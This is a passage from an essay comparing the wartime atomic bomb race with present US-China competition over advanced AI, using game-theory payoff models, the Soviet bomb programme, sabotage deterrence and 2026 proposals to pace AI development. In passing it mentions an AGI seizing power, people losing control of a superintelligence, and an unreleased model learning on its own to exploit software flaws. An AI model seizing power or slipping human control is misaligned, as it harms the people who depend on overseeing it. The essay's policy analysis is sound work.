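Officials expected Congress to investigate them if the bomb project failed. Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and that if it failed Congress would never investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Szilard later recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord considers having to answer to Congress a terrible reason to drop a bomb.

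An official's payoffs can therefore differ from the country's. Suppose that finishing the bomb costs 3 and the bomb is worth only 2, so the country loses 1 by going on. An official who would personally lose 4 in an investigation if the bomb went unfinished still prefers to finish. If such officials also control the information, nobody else can easily correct them.

Bethe, who headed theoretical physics at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" by the 1943 minutes, because he had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Los Alamos also influenced thinking in Washington. Malloy finds in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’* that early discussions in Washington were about military targets, and that the assumption that the bomb would fall on cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. No single person or body seems to have held one consistent view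 of what the bomb was for.

The documents show that officials badly wanted a working bomb, but not that anyone senior proposed stopping and lost the argument because of Congress. Nobody senior seems to have proposed stopping at all, which may be more important.

### The Soviet Union as the next rival

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, reports that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were dying in their thousands to hold down the German army.

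Rotblat published this account about forty years later. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, does not find it implausible but thinks it a little "too perfect". Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) reprints Groves's own later statement that he had never had any illusion "but that Russia was our enemy", and that he had run the project on that basis. This supports Rotblat's account, though Groves may have been claiming more foresight than he had.

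Groves gave different people different reasons for building the bomb. In January 1944 he told Dill that he could not rule out a German bomb. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the bomb should end the war sooner and save American lives, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead. He may have believed all of this, but each reason required finishing the bomb, so finishing it does not show which mattered most to him.

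Rivalry with the Soviet Union helps explain why the United States would want a bomb, but it is a weaker explanation for the hurry to build one. The Soviet project was tiny, and American officials expected no Soviet bomb for years. The wish to use the bomb before the war with Japan ended better explains the hurry.

### The scientists who had joined because of Germany

Many scientists had joined the project to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. Rotblat is the only one known to have left Los Alamos when that reason disappeared. By his own account, the size of the American effort had already made him doubt that Germany could be ahead. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Before he left, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the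 bomb. He showed that much of it was false, but they made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to visit Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing members who were not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. When he first told the story in 1985, he warned that he had left out personal elements that were not unimportant.

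The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner with Groves, so the news about Germany is more likely to have prompted his departure than the remark about the Soviets. Rotblat may also have wanted to go, and Chadwick may have been glad to let him. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the spread of the Alsos findings to keep the scientists working, so some of Rotblat's colleagues may not have known that Germany was out of the race.

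Rotblat thought the most common reason scientists with qualms stayed was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. These are the impressions of one man, who himself left the project, but they are consistent with how few scientists did.

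The largest protest came on 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test of the first bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory wrote that they had feared an atomic attack that the United States could answer only in kind, but "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to bomb Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, but they did not ask for the work to stop. They argued that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint", because the first country to use such weapons would set a precedent for others. Wigner, whose estimates had helped to raise the alarm about Germany in 1942, was one of the signers.

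Neither Truman nor Stimson saw Szilard's petition before Hiroshima. The archive file that holds the petition also contains two later lists that classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and note when many of them left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

Einstein had no part in the Manhattan Project, but he came to regret his 1939 letter to Roosevelt. According to Silver, he told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. In 1954, according to Shmoop's *Albert Einstein*, he called signing the letter his "one great mistake", though he added that the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification. This judgment was harsh, since the letter had not recommended making bombs. The two remarks are consistent if he thought his decision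 was reasonable on the evidence available in 1939 but regretted its consequences.

### How the Soviet Union learned of the bomb

The Soviet Union learned of the race as Germany was leaving it. Soviet physicists could see without the help of spies that a bomb might be possible. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged military work on uranium, relying mostly on research published abroad. After Germany invaded four months later, the Soviet government gave the subject a much lower priority.

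Intelligence from Britain revived Soviet interest in an atomic bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary and a Soviet spy, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, but according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the secret reports changed their minds.

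Another clue was the silence in foreign journals. Flerov inferred from it in 1942 that the Americans had a secret project. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, adds that he was then a lieutenant in the Red Army and wrote to Stalin to propose a Soviet bomb. Ord dates the same inference by Soviet physicists to 1940. If that is right, the silence made the American effort look larger than it was, because in 1940 the government was spending very little and the scientists were mostly censoring themselves.

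A small calculation shows how much silence can reveal. Suppose that a Soviet reader puts the chance of a secret American project at 20 per cent. If there is one, the journals fall silent nine times in ten. If there is none, they still do so two times in ten, because physicists have gone to work on radar. When the reader finds silence, the chance of a project rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18/0.34,

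or about 53 per cent. A steady supply of harmless papers could have hidden the project better. If it had kept the journals looking normal seven times in ten, a reader who saw normal journals would have put the chance at 18 per cent, close to where he started. But somebody would have had to write papers good enough to fool an expert, and Ord doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to avoid giving themselves away.

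After Hiroshima, American censors again revealed information by trying to hide it. On 12 August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned to set out what scientists could discuss in public. The first version contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The censors cut it from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

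### What the leader's work was worth to a follower

The Soviets could infer from silence that a project existed, but spies also told them its methods. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with the uranium spread evenly through the moderator, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. In March 1943 they learned from spies that the British and Americans were using natural uranium. They realized almost at once that natural uranium would work if it was arranged in lumps in a lattice. The same month they learned that a reactor would make plutonium for a bomb.

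Soviet intelligence got its most detailed material from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, worked there from August 1944 and passed on the design of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied more. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages.

Even so, the Soviet government did not race during the war. Stalin began a programme in late 1942 and early 1943 that the Wilson Center, an American research institute, describes as small-scale. The programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had to plead with Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and put Beria in charge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

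The earlier formula suggests why Hiroshima made such a difference. With the values used for Germany, 8 for *V* and 10 for *D*, suppose the Soviet government in 1943 put its own chance of success at 20 per cent and the American chance at 50 per cent. A bomb project was then worth 2.6, as in the earlier German example, which did not justify a full effort at a cost of 5. After Hiroshima the American chance was 100 per cent, and the Soviet chance might have risen to 90 per cent. That made the project worth 0.9 × 18, or 16.2, while the stolen designs might have cut its cost to 4.

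On these numbers, fear of the Americans was not the main cause. If Hiroshima had left the Soviet chance of success at 20 per cent, the project would have been worth only 3.6, less than its cost. If the Soviet government had felt no threat from an American bomb, so that *D* was zero, proof that a bomb worked would have made the project worth 7.2. The timing loosely fits this reading. The end of the war in Europe in May freed resources, but the great expansion came only after Hiroshima.

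Knowledge of the American work, whether stolen or shared, was not enough to build a bomb, because a country also had to commit the money and people. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some other Manhattan Project sites, so Britain knew much of the work without spying, but it did not test its first bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

Germany had some of the same clues. Hahn and his colleagues noticed the silence in the journals but believed that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. They had no copy of the MAUD report to change their minds, and no agent at Los Alamos. The contrast has limits, because the Soviet Union had both and still kept its wartime project small. The German scientists learned that they were wrong when the world heard about Hiroshima, but by then they were prisoners at Farm Hall and Germany had surrendered.

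The American decision to finish the bomb therefore helped bring a new rival into the race. Bohr had seen this danger in 1944 and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord thinks the Allies had little to lose by telling Stalin, since his spies had already told him. It is much less certain that telling him would have prevented a race, because Soviet physicists had proposed a bomb before they knew of any rival, and Stalin might have wanted one whatever the Americans told him.

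## How far the bomb race describes competition over AI

Some Americans want their government to copy the Manhattan Project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that the free world's survival would be at stake in such a race. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan for AI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

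The commission wanted the scale and urgency of the wartime project. Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a long lead could use part of it to slow down near the end for safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Other writers, such as Katzke and Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same history as a warning. Others have taken the 1946 American plans for international control of atomic energy as a model for a single international AI project.

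### Where the two cases differ

Ord wrote his history of the bomb partly for people developing later technologies such as AI, but he warns them not to treat it as a direct guide. In 2022 he listed three differences: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies or open academic groups might develop them instead of national programmes. He was right about the companies. His point about weapons looks weaker now, because the unreleased Anthropic model mentioned earlier had learned on its own to exploit the software flaws it found, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

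The table compares the two cases on the features that matter most in the race models.

| Feature | The bomb, 1939–45 | AI, the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Large, though slow production would have limited it at first | Disputed, and may require a long lead |
| Shared harm | Small, once physicists had ruled out a fire in the atmosphere | Possibly as bad as human extinction |
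| Enmity | Very high, in a total war | Lower, between rivals at peace |
| Decisiveness | Low in 1940, higher by 1942 | Uncertain |
| Visibility of progress | Almost none | Public products, but some hidden models |
| Verification | Out of the question during the war | Easier for data centres than for algorithms |
| Players | Governments | Firms as well as governments |

The greater shared harm is the best reason to think that competition over AI is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe. The system could seize power, its owners could misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over control. Even a perfect method of making AI do what its builders intend would remove only the first danger. A race would also leave less time to find such a method.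 If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

Enmity, the loss from a rival's safe victory relative to the loss from a disaster, is harder to judge. Someone who expects the United States to lose some trade and influence after a Chinese victory should put enmity close to zero if the disaster is extinction. Someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world might put it close to 1. In the earlier example with two teams, the risk of disaster is zero when enmity is 0.5 and 50 per cent when it is 1. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore disagree completely about how dangerous the race is because they expect different things from a Chinese victory.

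Firms make the AI race more dangerous by adding competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors mean fewer precautions, and a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. But firms also make the race easier to control in one way, because a government can impose the same rules on all the firms in its country. No government had that power over both Germany and the Allies.

AI developers can see far more of each other's work than Germany and America could in the 1940s, because companies sell their models and publish some of them. They may still misjudge who is ahead, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre but would have much more trouble checking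 whether somebody had discovered a better algorithm.

### Whether the first to finish would dominate

The case for racing assumes that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because a very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI but not one whose AI was a single step behind. If dominance requires a lead of fifteen steps instead of one, coming first is worth much less.

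They also think a long lead would be hard to keep. Developers' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a model. A follower can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb, but the Soviets still needed reactors and four years of intense work after Hiroshima. A country that stole an AI model would need only enough suitable chips to run it.

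The main objection is that AI could start to improve itself and quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the system, in which case no country would have the advantage. This reply weakens the case for racing but does not rule out a decisive lead.

In the RAND model, this doubt can change the type of game. With the values used earlier (10 for coming first, 2 for coming second, a 20 per cent chance that the slower country wins, and a shared harm of 1), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that coming first might bring no decisive advantage, in which case both countries get 6. A country whose rival holds back then gains by racing only if the chance of a decisive advantage is above about 42 per cent. Below that, the game is a trust dilemma.

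Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with three sets of illustrative payoffs.

| Assumptions | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dominance is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a country that treated its rival's choice as fixed would still have no reason to hold back.

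Their argument is much stronger if, as they also claim, racing makes a rival more likely to race. On the payoffs in the last row, if there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival would hold back when left alone, holding back is better as long as racing has more than a 12.5 per cent chance of provoking a rival that would otherwise hold back. If the chance that the rival would hold back is only 50 per cent, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. The case for restraint is therefore weaker when the rival is more likely to race anyway.

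Provocation is also a more serious concern than it was in the 1940s. The Allies could build their bomb without provoking Germany because the Germans did not know about the project. An American government that announces a race to AGI has to expect China to hear about it.

### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China is not racing the United States to build superintelligence and dominate the world. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public statements or the available evidence on investment.

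Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to general signs in 2025 that no country was racing to build AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. In 2026, the same two researchers, writing with Rendall, reached the same view of China. They added that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

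Much of the lobbying on the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the public does and gains from policies that favour racing. Compton was in a similar position in 1942, when he warned of German bombs while pressing for a faster American project.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. In February 2025 the technology company Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba's planned spending was large by Chinese standards, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each spent more on equipment and buildings in 2025 alone.

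People in China also talk of a race. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington sought a summit on AI in September 2026 because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries. Those partnerships suggest that China wants influence and customers, which it could want without trying to build superintelligence first.

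A company's ambition is weak evidence of a government's strategy, just as the German scientists' work was weak evidence of what the German state intended. But Germany in 1942 would have needed years to build the necessary plants, whereas China already has data centres and experienced engineers, so its government could turn a commercial effort into a national one fairly quickly. Even with good evidence that China is not racing today, the United States would therefore have less time to respond if that changed than the Allies would have had with Germany.

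A crash programme in AI would be harder to hide than Groves imagined a German bomb programme to be. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of electricity and many advanced chips, so failing to find such a build-up should be stronger evidence that no programme exists than failing to find a bomb project that might be run on a very small scale. But a data centre for commercial AI looks much like one for a bid for dominance, and reactor research posed the same problem in the 1940s.

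American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still have a reason to hurry even if there were proof that Beijing was not racing, because they compete with one another. During the war, the United States had a single bomb project and could have slowed it down once Germany was out of the race.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the plan, a state that saw a rival getting close would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres with missiles only as a last resort. If every major power expected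 this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that states want to dominate, and try to deter them with the threat of sabotage. In the usual payoffs, a country gets 4 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint. If a country whose project is sabotaged gets 1, racing against a rival that holds back becomes the worse choice once sabotage succeeds more than one time in three. Each side must believe the other's threat of sabotage, but doesn't have to trust its promises.

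Critics doubt that the threats would stay believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that large AI projects may become so well defended that cyberattacks no longer work, leaving only missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model there. They also point out that deterrence works only if every side already understands it is in force, and that a government which does not take superintelligence seriously has no reason to expect an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival, though they add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

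Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the plan in their 2025 article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more sympathetic and examined what would have to change for the plan to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Sabotage would probably also cause only a limited delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer and fewer targets. The Allied commando raid at Vemork similarly deprived Germany of at most half a year's heavy water. But the Allies were already at war and had little to fear from German retaliation. A state that attacked a Chinese or American data centre would risk nuclear war for a delay of unknown length.

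Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and even a temporary halt would give researchers time to make AI safer. They cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. Their caution seems right, because the threat would be most useful to a government with clear evidence of a bid for dominance, and that evidence is likely to be poor.

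### Proposals to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary and did not ask for an immediate halt (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI itself backed the idea, saying in a statement that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

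The signers treated the race as a trust dilemma in which the two sides lack the means to check on each other. In the RAND example with a shared harm of 4, a country should hold back only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that its rival will too. Monitoring that raised its confidence from 50 to 70 per cent would change its best choice from racing to holding back. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by racing, so the agreement would need penalties as well as monitoring.

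Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal in September. He restates its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

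The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines American legislation that would consist of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader power to control the pace of the most advanced work. One speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

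This proposal treats two races differently. Among American companies, it assumes something like a prisoner's dilemma, which a law can solve by penalizing racing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. Towards China, Amodei relies on a lead. The plan resembles what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader can proceed carefully even though the laggard races. It would work only while the lead was long, so the plan to slow down includes export controls.

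David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company turns regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, had already raised a related worry about the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

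Their objection concerns how the companies rank the outcomes. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in front, so it may prefer joint restraint for commercial reasons, while a company that is behind would rather keep racing. But Karpf also reports that two of Anthropic's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the plan in September, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law. Both facts count against the idea that the plan is only a way to hold back competitors, though neither shows that Anthropic would give up as much as they would.

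The American government has preferred voluntary measures. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That month Trump also declared that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was ahead of China. If these statements reflect American policy, the United States may prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this preference deadlock, and better verification alone would not change the American choice.

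Relations with China have been less one-sided than those statements suggest. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. After Xi's visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Yet The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down wider cooperation. Two governments can consistently want both a hotline and a race, because both lose if an accident is mistaken for an attack.

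Talks can also go wrong because of who attends them. At a meeting in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch, and lists export controls and models that anyone can download among the issues that new talks would have to address.

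American AI policy could change in 2027, because the Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to take up AI legislation, but the White House may oppose it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, have been poorly received outside the company.

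Britain is seeking an agreement on AI among many countries. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. Burnham wants this agreement before a dedicated British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

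Burnham's plan assumes the shared harm is large enough that every country would want AI controlled if the others accepted the same checks. This is a trust dilemma with many players. But none of the four guardrails limits speed, so a country could accept all of them and still race. The compact might make a race safer without ending it, much as careful plant design would have made the Manhattan Project safer without stopping the bomb.

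States can cooperate in some ways without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods of keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing such methods makes sense even for a government that intends to race, unless the methods also help its rival build more powerful systems.
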